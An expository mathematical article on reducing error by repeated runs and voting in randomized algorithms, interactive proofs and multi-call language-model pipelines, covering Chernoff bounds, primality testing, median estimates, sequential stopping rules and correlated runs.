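# Error reduction by repetition in randomized algorithms, interactive proofs and AI models

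## What repetition promises and what it assumes

A randomized algorithm tosses coins as it works and uses the results to choose some of its steps. It can therefore give different answers to the same question, and some may be wrong. The standard remedy is error reduction by repetition, also called amplification. The algorithm is run several times on the same input, with new coin tosses each time, and the final answer is decided by majority vote, meaning the answer that more than half of the runs give. If one run errs with probability 1/3, a majority of three errs with probability 7/27, or about 26 per cent, which is a small improvement for three times the work. A majority of eleven errs about 12 per cent of the time. The error keeps shrinking exponentially as runs are added, and a few hundred runs bring it below one in a million.

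The usual first example is testing whether two formulas represent the same polynomial. Multiplying out easily shows that $(x+y)^2$ and $x^2+y^2$ differ, but it is impractical for long formulas because the expanded version may be exponentially longer. The randomized test avoids the expansion by subtracting one formula from the other, picking random numbers for the variables and computing the value. Any value other than zero proves that the formulas differ. A value of zero suggests that they are the same, though different formulas can also give zero for an unlucky choice of numbers.

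The Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the probability of this error. If a polynomial of degree $d$ is not identically zero, and each variable takes a random value from a set $S$ of numbers, then it equals zero with probability at most $d/|S|$. With $2d$ numbers in the set, the test is wrong at most half the time. In the schoolchild's case the difference is $2xy$, which has degree 2, so four numbers are enough, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. Seven of the sixteen possible pairs contain a zero, and the test wrongly reports an identity for those seven. The probability that ten runs with new random pairs all make this error is $(7/16)^{10}$, about one in 3,900.

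Randomness helps a good deal here. Lance Fortnow points out in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that this test decides in randomized polynomial time whether an algebraic circuit of moderate degree computes anything other than zero. (Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) A similar-looking question asked of logical formulas is whether some setting of the variables makes the formula true. That question is NP-complete even for formulas with two layers of ANDs and ORs, which makes it as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

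### Error over coins and error over inputs

The probability of 1/2 in the identity test is over the algorithm's coin tosses, not over the choice of polynomial, as Vadhan stresses in *The Power of Randomness*. The bound holds for any fixed pair of formulas, however awkward.

The coin tosses can be treated as a second input. Barak, in *Modeling randomized computation*, writes $A(x;r)$ for the result of algorithm $A$ on input $x$ when its coin tosses come out as the string $r$. Once $x$ and $r$ are fixed, nothing random remains. The results can be pictured as a table with a row for every input, a column for every string of coin tosses, and a cross in each cell where the answer is wrong. An algorithm with error 1/3 has crosses in at most a third of *every* row. The chance of error is therefore at most 1/3 even if an enemy who has read the program chooses the input, as long as the enemy doesn't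 know the coin tosses in advance. Someone who knows that the identity test is about to try $x=0$ and $y=3$ can make it fail by submitting $2xy$, which is 0 at that point but not everywhere.

A program that tosses no coins might be right on 90 per cent of inputs and wrong on the rest. Its table has whole rows of crosses, because the program returns the same wrong answer on a bad input however many times it is rerun. Crosses fill only 10 per cent of its table, against about 33 per cent for the randomized algorithm, so by that measure it may well be the better of the two. But repetition can reduce the error of only the randomized algorithm.

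Vadhan's name for algorithms that are correct only on randomly chosen inputs is "heuristics". A heuristic may toss coins too, and then, as Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006), in *Average-Case Complexity*, observe, it has two ways to fail: it can meet an input on which it is no good, or it can meet a good input and make a bad toss. They add that when a definition permits wrong answers anyway, it need not keep the two kinds of failure apart. Anyone who means to repeat the heuristic does have to keep them apart. Here are some programs that all score 90 per cent on a single run with a random input:

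| How the 90 per cent arises | Score after a majority of 11 runs | Score after very many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Right with probability 0.9 on every input | 99.97% | approaches 100% |
| Always right on 90% of inputs, always wrong on the rest | 90% | 90% |
| Always right on five inputs in six, right with probability 0.4 on the sixth | about 87% | approaches 83% |

Repetition makes the program in the bottom row worse. On its difficult inputs, a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, so taking a vote makes the wrong answer even more likely.

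### Independence and the two conditions

Two events are independent when the probability that both occur equals the product of their separate probabilities. A series of runs is independent when the probability of any pattern of right and wrong answers equals the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. Knowing the earlier results then does not change the probability that the next answer is right.

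Barak's proof that majority voting works requires "fresh and independent" coins in each run. That is enough when the input is fixed. Whether a run is right then depends only on its coins, so independent coins give independent answers, and this needs no separate proof for each algorithm. If the input is also random, the answers are no longer independent. For example, if the program that uses no coins and is right on 90 per cent of inputs is run twice on the same random input, each run is wrong with probability 1/10. The probability that both are wrong is also 1/10, not 1/100, because an input that makes one run fail makes the other fail too.

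Repetition by majority vote therefore rests on two conditions. Each run must toss fresh coins, meaning new random bits independent of the input and of earlier runs, and a single run must be more likely right than wrong on the given input. A program can be right more often than not on average over inputs and still fail the second condition on some of them, as the program that voting makes worse shows. If both conditions hold, the error of the vote falls exponentially with the number of runs. The rate depends on the gap, the amount by which the probability of a correct run exceeds 1/2. It can be calculated with Chernoff bounds, which limit how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value.

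### How much a single run may err

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems by the error that they tolerate in one run. The subject goes back to a 1977 paper in which Gill took a probabilistic machine's answer on an input to be the output that occurs with probability greater than 1/2. The main classes all require polynomial running time, and differ in their thresholds:

| Class | Chance of "yes" when the true answer is yes | Chance of "yes" when the true answer is no | How to combine runs |
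|---|---|---|---|
| RP (randomized polynomial time) | at least 1/2 | 0 | "yes" if any run says yes |
| coRP | 1 | at most 1/2 | "no" if any run says no |
| BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time) | at least 2/3 | at most 1/3 | majority vote |
| PP (probabilistic polynomial time) | more than 1/2 | at most 1/2 | counting votes, but over exponentially many runs |

RP and coRP describe one-sided error, where only one of the two answers can be wrong and the other is conclusive. The identity test belongs to coRP, since two identical formulas always pass. One-sided error greatly relaxes the second condition. An RP-style algorithm might recognize a true "yes" only one time in ten. On such inputs it is usually wrong, and a majority vote would nearly always be wrong too. But a single "yes" is conclusive, and the probability that fifty runs all miss it is $0.9^{50}$, about half of one per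 cent. Vadhan notes that the threshold of 1/2 could be any constant between 0 and 1, or even shrink like one over a polynomial in the input's length, without changing the class.

BPP allows two-sided error, meaning that either answer can be wrong, so no single run is conclusive. Its thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3 are also arbitrary. Barak shows that requiring a success probability of 0.51 on every input defines the same class as requiring $1-2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the length of the input, because polynomially many runs are enough to raise the first probability to the second. The gap between the thresholds can even shrink as inputs grow, provided that it shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial in $n$.

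PP drops that proviso, which makes it a poor model of practical computing. Suppose we want to know whether any setting of a logical formula's 50 variables makes it true. An algorithm tries one setting at random and answers yes if it works. Otherwise, it tosses a coin to choose between yes and no. If no setting satisfies the formula, the algorithm answers yes exactly half the time. If one setting does, it answers yes with probability $1/2 + 2^{-51}$. This meets the definition of PP, so the notoriously hard satisfiability problem lies in the class. But telling the two probabilities apart by counting answers takes on the order of $2^{102}$ runs, whereas trying every setting takes $2^{50}$. The theorem about majority votes applies whenever a single run is more likely right than wrong, but such a run can still be useless if the gap is too small.

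Barak gives reasons to believe that polynomial-time algorithms do not need coins at all, which would mean that BPP equals P, the class of problems that ordinary polynomial-time algorithms solve. OpenAI announced the same answer in October 2026 for algorithms whose memory grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, lists a full derandomization of this kind of computation among the company's results, but cautions that nobody had yet fully verified the proofs. OpenAI then released what Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) calls a claimed proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

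### Provers and verifiers

Repetition also reduces error in interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985 in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier has limited computing power but can toss coins and ask questions. Suppose that the verifier is colour-blind and the statement is that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they changed places. If the colours differ, an honest prover always answers correctly. The probability that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true statement is the protocol's completeness, here 1. If the colours are the same, the prover can only guess. The highest probability with which a cheating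 prover can convince the verifier of a false statement is the soundness error, here 1/2. Twenty rounds, each with a new hidden coin toss, reduce it to less than one in a million. Unlike the input to a randomized algorithm, which stays the same from run to run, a prover can remember earlier rounds and change tactics.

### Why the question arises for AI

Developers now build AI systems out of many model calls, where a call is one execution of a model on a given prompt. An agent carrying out a long task may make hundreds of calls, each depending on the ones before. If a single bad call ruins the result, and the calls fail independently, then 100 calls that are each 99 per cent reliable all succeed with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. If each call is 99.9 per cent reliable, the probability rises to about 90 per cent. A modest improvement in each call can therefore make the whole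 task much more likely to succeed, and voting over several calls is the obvious way to get that improvement. Some proposals for safe AI use the same idea, called reliability amplification, to build an AI policy that very rarely fails from one that usually behaves well.

A language model ordinarily picks its words by random draws, so a call does toss coins of a sort. The second condition is more doubtful. According to the blog Garry's List, the research group Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 eleven independent times on a problem that Naskręcki had designed to defeat current models, and one attempt succeeded. Anyone able to recognize a correct solution can keep that attempt, much as a single "yes" settles the matter for an RP algorithm. A vote would not single it out, because a right answer returned only once can at best tie with any wrong answer that another call returned.

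A model's test score also doesn't show which questions a vote would help with. A model that scores 90 per cent may have a 90 per cent chance of getting each question right, or it may get the same 90 per cent of questions right every time and the rest wrong every time. Distinguishing these cases requires asking the model each question many times.

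## How many runs are needed

The number of runs needed depends on how often a single run succeeds and how small an error probability the user will accept. It grows only logarithmically as the acceptable error shrinks, so an error of one in a million takes twice as many runs as one in a thousand. The success rate of a single run matters much more, and its effect differs between one-sided and two-sided error.

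### When one answer is conclusive

If an algorithm's "yes" is always correct but its "no" may be wrong, run it with fresh random bits until it answers yes, and answer no if $t$ runs pass without one. When the true answer is yes and each run answers yes with probability $p$, all $t$ runs miss it with probability $(1-p)^t$. Because $1-p$ is never more than $e^{-p}$, the error is at most $e^{-pt}$, so $\ln(1/\delta)/p$ runs, rounded up, are enough for any target error $\delta$. *Probabilistic Time Classes, Concentration Inequalities, Error Reduction* (Bun, 2023) gives the theorem in essentially this form. For an algorithm that recognizes a true yes one time in ten, the formula gives 139 runs for an error of one in a million, and exact calculation gives 132.

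Some problems have two such algorithms, one whose yes is conclusive and one whose no is conclusive. Alternating between them until one gives its conclusive answer never produces an error, but the running time is not known in advance. If each algorithm finds its evidence with probability at least 2/3, this takes at most one and a half rounds on average. The conversion also works in the other direction. Stopping a never-wrong algorithm at three times its average running time, and answering no if it has not finished, gives an algorithm with a fixed time limit and a one-sided error of at most 1/3. The error bound follows from Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity reaches three times its average with probability at most 1/3.

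### The Miller–Rabin test for primes

The best-known use of one-sided repetition is testing whether a number is prime. Cryptographic systems such as RSA need primes hundreds of digits long, which are too large to test by trying every possible divisor. Fermat's little theorem gives a quicker check. If $n$ is prime and $b$ is any whole number from 1 to $n-1$, $b^{n-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. If the remainder is anything else, $b$ is called a witness, and it proves that $n$ is composite without revealing a factor. For example, $2^{14}$ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime.

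If $n$ has at least one witness that shares no factor with it, at least half of all bases are witnesses, because multiplying the non-witnesses by that witness gives a different witness for each one. Ten random bases then all miss with probability at most 1/1,024. Some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, have no such witness. The smallest is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. A base that shares a factor with a Carmichael number still exposes it, but such bases are rare when the prime factors are large. If the number has three prime factors of 100 digits each, fewer than one base in $10^{98}$ works. Repetition is useless on such an input because $p$ is practically zero. Valiant and Wootters (2026) note in *Primality Testing* that there are infinitely many Carmichael numbers but they are much rarer than primes, so people use Fermat's test to find primes when a mistake would do little harm.

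The Miller–Rabin test adds a check on square roots. Modulo a prime, the number 1 has only two square roots, 1 and $-1$ (which is the same remainder as $n-1$). If $a^2$ leaves a remainder of 1, then $n$ divides $a^2-1 = (a-1)(a+1)$, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Modulo a composite number there can be other roots, and finding one proves that the number is composite. A single run on an odd number $n$ goes as follows:

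1. Write $n-1$ as $2^k m$ with $m$ odd.
2. Draw a random base $b$ between 2 and $n-2$, and compute the remainder of $b^m$.
3. If the remainder is 1 or $-1$, the number passes this run.
4. Otherwise, square the remainder up to $k-1$ times. If it becomes $-1$ along the way, the number passes. If it never does, the number is composite.

A prime always passes, because its sequence of squares must end at 1 and, modulo a prime, only 1 and $-1$ square to 1. In *Primality Tests*, Klappenecker (2018) tests 561 with base 2. Here $560 = 2^4 \times 35$, and $2^{35}$ leaves a remainder of 263 when divided by 561. Repeated squaring gives 166, then 67, then 1. Since 67 is a square root of 1 other than 1 or $-1$, 561 is composite. This root also leads to a factor, because 561 must divide $67^2 - 1 = 66 \times 68$, and the greatest common divisor of 66 and 561 is 33.

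*Four Primality Testing Algorithms* gives a theorem that bounds the error of the Miller–Rabin test. An odd composite $n$ above 9 passes for at most a quarter of the bases that share no factor with it, and for none of the bases that do. A random base therefore fails to detect a composite with probability at most 1/4, and 40 independent bases all fail with probability at most $4^{-40} = 2^{-80}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-25}$. The error is one-sided, as in Rabin's *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* (1980). The answer "composite" is always true, while "prime" has a provably small chance of being false. Klappenecker remarks that after 30 rounds a hardware fault is more likely than a failure of the test, so there is little reason to run many more.

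The bound of 1/4 is pessimistic for most numbers. For $221 = 13 \times 17$ it allows up to 55 non-witnesses among the 220 bases, but *The Rabin-Miller Probabilistic Primality Test* reports only six. Still, nobody has proved a smaller bound for an arbitrary $n$, according to *Prime Testing* in the manual of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers.

### What a passed test is worth

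The same manual also says that a number which passes with one random base has at most a 1/4 chance of being composite. That doesn't follow from the theorem, which limits the probability that a composite number passes. The probability that a number which has passed is composite also depends on how common primes are. Klappenecker calculates it with Bayes' rule. Roughly one in 710 random 1,024-bit numbers (about 308 digits) is prime. If every composite passed one round with probability 1/4, about 177 composites would pass for every prime that did. After five rounds, the bound guarantees only a 59 per cent chance that a number which has passed is prime. After 40 rounds, the chance that it is composite is below one in $10^{21}$.

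The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns against the same confusion in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*. For RSA's secret primes, its table of minimum rounds requires four rounds at 1,024 bits and two at 2,048 bits to keep the chance of ending up with a composite below $2^{-100}$. On the worst-case bound, two rounds let a composite through with probability as high as 1/16. The $2^{-100}$ figure is an average over the candidates as well as the test's random choices. It is valid because the user draws the candidates at random, and a large random composite hardly ever has many non-witnesses.

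They don't apply when someone else supplies the number, since that person may have picked an unusually bad one. Guaranteeing an error of at most $2^{-100}$ for every composite requires using the factor of 1/4 per round, which takes 50 rounds. The bases must also be random, because people have constructed composites that pass tests with known, fixed bases.

### Deriving the majority-vote bound

With two-sided error, the standard procedure is a majority vote over $t$ runs, with $t$ fixed in advance. To bound its error, fix the input and let $p$ be the probability that one run is right. Let $X_i$ be 1 if run $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that $S = X_1 + \dots + X_t$ is the number of right runs. The vote can fail only if $S \le t/2$, counting a tie as a failure.

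Markov's inequality applied to the number of wrong runs gives a weak bound that doesn't improve with $t$. The trick is to apply it to an exponential instead. For any positive number $\lambda$, the condition $S \le t/2$ is the same as $e^{-\lambda S} \ge e^{-\lambda t/2}$. The probability that a non-negative quantity reaches some level is at most its average divided by that level, so, writing $E$ for an average over the coins,

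$$\Pr[S \le t/2] \;\le\; e^{\lambda t/2}\, E\big[e^{-\lambda S}\big].$$

Because $S$ is a sum, $e^{-\lambda S}$ is a product with one factor for each run:

$$E\big[e^{-\lambda S}\big] = E\big[e^{-\lambda X_1} \cdots e^{-\lambda X_t}\big] = E\big[e^{-\lambda X_1}\big] \cdots E\big[e^{-\lambda X_t}\big] = \big(1-p+p\,e^{-\lambda}\big)^t.$$

The proof uses fresh coins at the second equals sign. They make the factors independent, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages, which is not true in general. If every run reused the first run's coins, all the $X_i$ would be equal and the average would be $1-p+p\,e^{-\lambda t}$. The rest of the proof would then give a bound of $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for every $t$, the same as for a single run.

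With fresh coins, combining the two lines gives

$$\Pr[S \le t/2] \;\le\; \big((1-p)\,e^{\lambda/2} + p\,e^{-\lambda/2}\big)^t.$$

This holds for every positive $\lambda$, so we may choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. The two terms in the bracket have a fixed product, $p(1-p)$, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at $e^{\lambda} = p/(1-p)$, which is a legitimate choice only if $p$ exceeds 1/2, since $\lambda$ has to be positive. Both terms then equal $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the result is

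$$\Pr[\text{the vote is wrong}] \;\le\; \big(4p(1-p)\big)^{t/2}.$$

The more familiar version uses the gap $d = p - 1/2$. Since $4p(1-p) = 1-4d^2$, and $1-4d^2$ is at most $e^{-4d^2}$, the error is at most

$$e^{-2td^2}.$$

This is Hoeffding's form of the bound. Setting it equal to the target error $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives $t = \ln(1/\delta)/(2d^2)$.

For $p = 2/3$ the gap is 1/6, and Hoeffding's form becomes $e^{-t/18}$, as in Trevisan's *Computational Complexity Handout 4* (2010). For an error probability of at most one in a million, this bound gives 249 runs. The sharper bound $(8/9)^{t/2}$ gives 235, and adding up the exact probabilities shows that 193 are enough, so Hoeffding's figure is about 30 per cent higher than necessary. Under Hoeffding's form, each further tenfold reduction in error takes about 41 more runs.

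These numbers are manageable because the error bound falls exponentially with the number of runs. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of the count, bounds the error of the same vote by $8/t$, so it would require eight million runs. However, it needs much less independence, since it holds as long as every *pair* of runs is independent.

Trevisan states the theorem for independent runs that may have different success probabilities, and the guarantee depends on the average of those probabilities. A vote among several different randomized algorithms can therefore work even if one or two of them are wrong more than half the time on the input, provided that the others are right often enough to compensate.

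### The cost of a small gap

The number of runs grows as $1/d^2$, so halving the gap makes the vote four times as expensive:

| Chance that one run is right | Gap | Runs for an error of 1 in 1,000 (Hoeffding) | Runs for 1 in a million (Hoeffding) | Runs for 1 in a million (sharper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 22 | 44 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 56 | 111 | 97 |
| 2/3 | 1/6 | 125 | 249 | 235 |
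| 0.6 | 0.1 | 346 | 691 | 677 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 1,382 | 2,764 | 2,750 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 34,539 | 69,078 | 69,064 |
| 0.501 | 0.001 | 3,453,878 | 6,907,756 | 6,907,742 |

The two bounds differ noticeably only when single runs are already good. For small gaps $d$, the number of runs that voting needs grows as $1/d^2$, and no better proof would remove the square. On average, the number of right runs exceeds half the total by $td$, while chance moves the count up or down by roughly $\sqrt{t}/2$. The surplus is clearly larger than this variation only when $\sqrt{t}$ is several times larger than $1/(2d)$.

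Bun lists how many runs are needed when the gap shrinks with the length $n$ of the input. A gap of $1/n^2$ requires on the order of $n^4$ runs to reach BPP's success probability of 2/3. From there, a number of runs proportional to $n$ reduces the error to $2^{-10n}$. But a gap of $2^{-n}$ requires on the order of $n \cdot 2^{2n}$ runs to reach an error of $2^{-n}$.

Voting is no practical help with PP because PP sets no minimum gap. With a gap of $2^{-50}$, reducing the error to one in a million takes about $9 \times 10^{30}$ runs, or about 280 trillion years on a computer doing a billion runs a second.

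One-sided error takes far fewer runs to reduce, because the number of runs grows as $1/p$ rather than $1/d^2$. If an algorithm whose yes answers are conclusive recognizes a true yes with probability $2^{-50}$ per run, the same computer reaches an error of one in a million in about six months. The number of runs is still exponential in general. Bun points out that one-sided algorithms with *any* positive chance of recognizing a true yes solve exactly the problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

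Repetition can also overcome a low success rate with two-sided error if we know roughly how often the algorithm answers yes in each case. Suppose that it answers yes with probability at least 0.3 when yes is true, and at most 0.1 when no is true. When yes is true, it may be wrong in up to 70% of runs, so a majority vote could almost always return no. We can fix this by answering yes if more than a fifth of the runs do. Hoeffding's bound then applies with 0.1, half the distance between the two probabilities, in place of $d$, so 691 runs reduce the error to at most one in a million.

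### Many possible answers

When an algorithm can return many different answers, the right one need not win more than half of the votes. A plurality vote takes the most frequent answer, and it works if the right answer is likelier than any single wrong one. Let $p$ be the probability of the right answer and $q$ that of some particular wrong one. The earlier derivation carries over with a variable that is $1$ for the right answer, $-1$ for this rival and $0$ for everything else. The probability that the rival draws level or gets ahead in $t$ runs comes out as at most

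$$\big(1-(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2\big)^t.$$

Summing this over all wrong answers gives an upper bound on the vote's error. If there is only one wrong answer, $q$ is $1-p$ and the formula reduces to the sharper majority bound.

For example, suppose that a run gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and each of seven wrong answers with probability 0.1. Requiring more than half of the votes would almost never produce a result, but the most common answer among 287 runs is wrong less than one time in a million. If four of the wrong answers were replaced by a single one with probability 0.4, that answer would win almost every time, even though single runs would be right just as often. The reliability of voting therefore depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on how frequent they are. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which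 uses voting over answers from language models, accordingly relies on the condition that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

A plurality vote also requires deciding which answers are the same. If some runs return "0.5" and others "1/2", a program that compares the text splits the right answer's votes between the two. Meyerson and colleagues count only exact matches in their experiments, but suggest that a classifier, possibly another language model, could group answers that mean the same thing.

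### Numerical estimates

A majority vote doesn't help when the output is a number that varies slightly from run to run. The natural replacement is the median, the middle value when the results are sorted, and success means being within some tolerance of the true value. *Improving Monte Carlo randomized approximation schemes* (Huber, 2014) lists problems for which the practical algorithms produce this kind of output, such as estimating the volume of a convex body in many dimensions.

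If more than half of the results lie in an interval, the median does too, because those results are consecutive in the sorted list and must include the middle of the list. The median can therefore fall outside the interval only if at least half of the runs do, so the majority-vote bound applies unchanged. *The Median Method* (Karayel, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof that if each of $n$ independent runs lands in the interval with probability $1/2+\alpha$, the median does so with probability at least $1-e^{-2\alpha^2 n}$.

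The mean lacks this protection because one extreme result can change it by any amount. The mean of 97, 98, 101, 103 and 5,000 is about 1,080, while the median is 101.

The median has an advantage over a vote because it can be reliable even when most runs fall outside the interval. It is too low only if at least half of the runs are too low, and too high only if at least half are too high, so each of these errors only needs to have probability less than 1/2 in a single run. For example, if an algorithm is within tolerance 40 per cent of the time, too low 30 per cent and too high 30 per cent, the median of 182 runs is outside the interval with probability less than one in a million.

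Often a single sample is too noisy even for that, and the usual solution is to combine the two methods. The median of means divides the samples into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. Averaging reduces the noise until a group's mean is within tolerance more often than not, and the median then makes the remaining failures exponentially rare. According to the lecture notes *Median of Means Proof, More General Chernoff Bounds*, an estimate within a relative error $\varepsilon$, with failure probability $\delta$, takes a number of samples proportional to

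$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}^2} \cdot \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} \cdot \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation of a sample is as large as its mean, and the user wants to estimate the mean to within 10 per cent. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of 300 samples is outside that range with probability at most 1/3. The median of 249 such averages, which takes 74,700 samples in total, is outside it with probability less than one in a million. A single average would need 100 million samples to get the same guarantee from Chebyshev's inequality.

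### Stopping early

The simplest way to avoid unnecessary runs is to stop a majority vote once the remaining runs cannot change the outcome. A vote over 193 runs with $p = 2/3$ can stop when one answer has 97 votes, which takes about 145 runs on average. The error is the same as for the full vote.

A better rule is to stop as soon as one answer is $k$ votes ahead of the other. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players start with $k$ coins each and the loser of each round gives the winner one coin, until one player has none left. Each run is a round, and the player representing the right answer wins it with probability $p$. The rule errs if that player runs out of coins.

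To find the probability of that, take any sequence of runs that ends with the wrong answer $k$ votes ahead. It contains some number $r$ of right runs and $r+k$ wrong ones, so its probability is $p^r(1-p)^{r+k}$. Now exchange right and wrong throughout. The new sequence ends with the right answer $k$ votes ahead and has probability $p^{r+k}(1-p)^r$, which is larger by a factor of $(p/(1-p))^k$. Every sequence that ends badly pairs off in this way with one that ends well. The rule is therefore $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely to end with the right answer as with the wrong one, and since it eventually stops with probability 1,

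$$\Pr[\text{error}] = \frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k}}.$$

Unlike the bounds for a fixed number of runs, this is an exact value. The average number of runs is also easy to find. Each run increases the right answer's lead by $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$ on average, and the rule nearly always stops when the lead is $k$, so it takes about $k/(2p-1)$ runs. These are the figures for an error of at most one in a million:

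| Chance that one run is right | Lead required, $k$ | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 26 |
| 2/3 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 175 |
| 0.55 | 69 | 690 |
| 0.51 | 346 | 17,300 |

For small gaps, this is about a quarter of the runs that the sharper bound requires for a vote with a fixed number of runs. The number of runs still grows as $1/d^2$, because the required lead and the number of runs needed to extend the lead by one vote both grow as $1/d$.

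The rule can leave out the total number of votes because, if $p$ is known, a score of 120 to 100 is exactly as strong evidence as a score of 20 to 0. The extra hundred votes on each side are equally probable whichever answer is right, so they cancel out. Meyerson and colleagues chose the rule because of its connection with the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical procedure that keeps sampling until the evidence for one hypothesis over another is strong enough. No other procedure with equally small error probabilities takes fewer samples on average.

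The drawback of this method is that the number of runs isn't known in advance. A fixed vote can do all its runs at once on separate machines, but here the votes must be counted along the way to decide when to stop. At least $k$ runs are always needed, so the first $k$ can be done in parallel.

The rule uses more runs on harder inputs. With $k=20$, it takes only about 20 runs if single runs are right 99 per cent of the time. If they are right 55 per cent of the time, it takes about 190 runs, and the error rises to 1.8 per cent. If they are right only 40 per cent of the time, the rule stops after about 100 runs and returns the right answer in only about one case in 3,300. A user who sees only a lead of 20 votes cannot tell this case from one in which the answer is usually right.

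With more than two possible answers, the rule is to stop when one is $k$ votes ahead of every other. Meyerson and colleagues know of no exact formula for the error here, because the races between pairs of answers depend on one another. To simplify, they assume that all the wrong runs give the same answer.

If the right answer has probability $p$ and a rival has probability $q$, the chance that the rival ever leads the right answer by $k$ votes is at most $(q/p)^k$. Summing this over the rivals bounds the total error. In the example with one right answer at 0.3 and seven wrong ones at 0.1, requiring a lead of 15 votes keeps the error below one in a million. The right answer gains an average of 0.2 votes per run on each rival, so the vote takes somewhat more than 75 runs on average, compared with 287 for a plurality vote of fixed size.

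## What goes wrong without fresh coins

The majority-vote proof uses independence in only one place, where it replaces the average of a product with the product of the averages. Suppose that something random affects all the runs at once, such as a seed that they share or a sample of data that the program draws before the first run. Call it $C$, and let $p(C)$ be the probability that a single run is right once $C$ has taken a particular value. For each value of $C$ the runs are still independent, so the replacement is valid for that value. Averaging over $C$ then gives

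$$E\big[e^{-\lambda S}\big] = E\Big[\big(1-p(C)+p(C)\,e^{-\lambda}\big)^t\Big] \;\ge\; \big(1-p+p\,e^{-\lambda}\big)^t,$$

where $S$ is again the number of right runs and $p$ is the average of $p(C)$. The inequality holds because the average of a $t$-th power is at least the $t$-th power of the average. The proof needed an upper limit on the left-hand side, and this is a lower one, so the exponential bound no longer follows.

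### One seed for every run

Most programs get their coins from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic procedure that stretches a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking bits. Two runs with the same input and the same seed toss the same coins and return the same answer. If one run errs with probability 1/3, so does a vote among any number of runs that share its seed, though the unanimous result makes the vote look more trustworthy than it is.

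Programmers often fix the seed so that they can reproduce a result while looking for a bug. Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018), in *Prime and Prejudice*, found that the primality test in version 6.1.2 of the arithmetic library GMP restarted its random number generator in the same state on every call. The rounds within a call used different bases, but a cautious user who ran a 15-round test ten times on the same number got the same 15 bases every time, whereas a single call with 150 rounds would have used 150 bases.

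### Correlation and the effective number of votes

Usually the runs share only part of their randomness, so their answers are correlated but not identical. Each $X_i$, which is 1 if run $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, has variance $p(1-p)$. Let $r$ be the correlation between any two runs, which is their covariance divided by $p(1-p)$. It is 0 for independent runs and 1 for runs that always succeed or fail together.

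The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are $t$ variances and $t(t-1)$ covariances, one for each ordered pair of runs. Dividing by $t^2$ gives the variance of the share of votes that are right:

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{S}{t}\right) = \frac{t\,p(1-p) + t(t-1)\,r\,p(1-p)}{t^2} = p(1-p)\,\frac{1+(t-1)r}{t}.$$

When $r=0$, the variance of the vote share is $p(1-p)/t$, which approaches zero as runs are added. When $r$ is positive, the variance approaches $r\,p(1-p)$ instead, so the vote share still fluctuates no matter how many runs there are.

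The effective number of votes is the number of independent runs whose vote share would have the same variance. Setting $p(1-p)/t_{\text{eff}}$ equal to the expression above gives

$$t_{\text{eff}} = \frac{t}{1+(t-1)r},$$

which tends to $1/r$. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand runs are worth 9.9 independent ones, and a million are still worth fewer than ten. At a correlation of 0.01, a thousand runs are worth 91.

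For independent runs with $p=2/3$, Chebyshev's bound on the error was $8/t$. With correlated runs, the effective number replaces $t$, so the bound becomes $8/t_{\text{eff}}$, which never falls below $8r$. Even with a correlation of 0.01, the bound stays above 8 per cent however many runs are made. Runs that share randomness can still have $r=0$ for every pair, and algorithms that save random bits make use of this.

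The effective number of votes measures how much the vote share fluctuates, not how often the vote is wrong. When the effective number is ten, the error can shrink to zero as more votes are added, or it can stay at 10 per cent.

### The error floor

What decides between these outcomes is whether the shared cause ever makes a wrong answer likelier than the right one. Suppose that the runs are independent once $C$ is known, and that $p(C)$ is never exactly 1/2. Then, as the number of runs grows,

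$$\Pr[\text{the vote is wrong}] \;\longrightarrow\; \Pr\big[p(C) < \tfrac12\big].$$

To prove this, fix a value of $C$. If $p(C)$ is above 1/2, the majority-vote bound applies, and the error is at most $e^{-2t(p(C)-1/2)^2}$, which tends to 0. If $p(C)$ is below 1/2, the same bound with right and wrong exchanged shows that the probability of a correct vote tends to 0, so the error tends to 1. The overall error is the average of these errors over $C$, so it tends to the probability that $p(C)$ is below 1/2. This limit is immediate when $C$ has finitely many values, because the average is a weighted sum, and it also holds for infinitely many values by the bounded convergence theorem, because error probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

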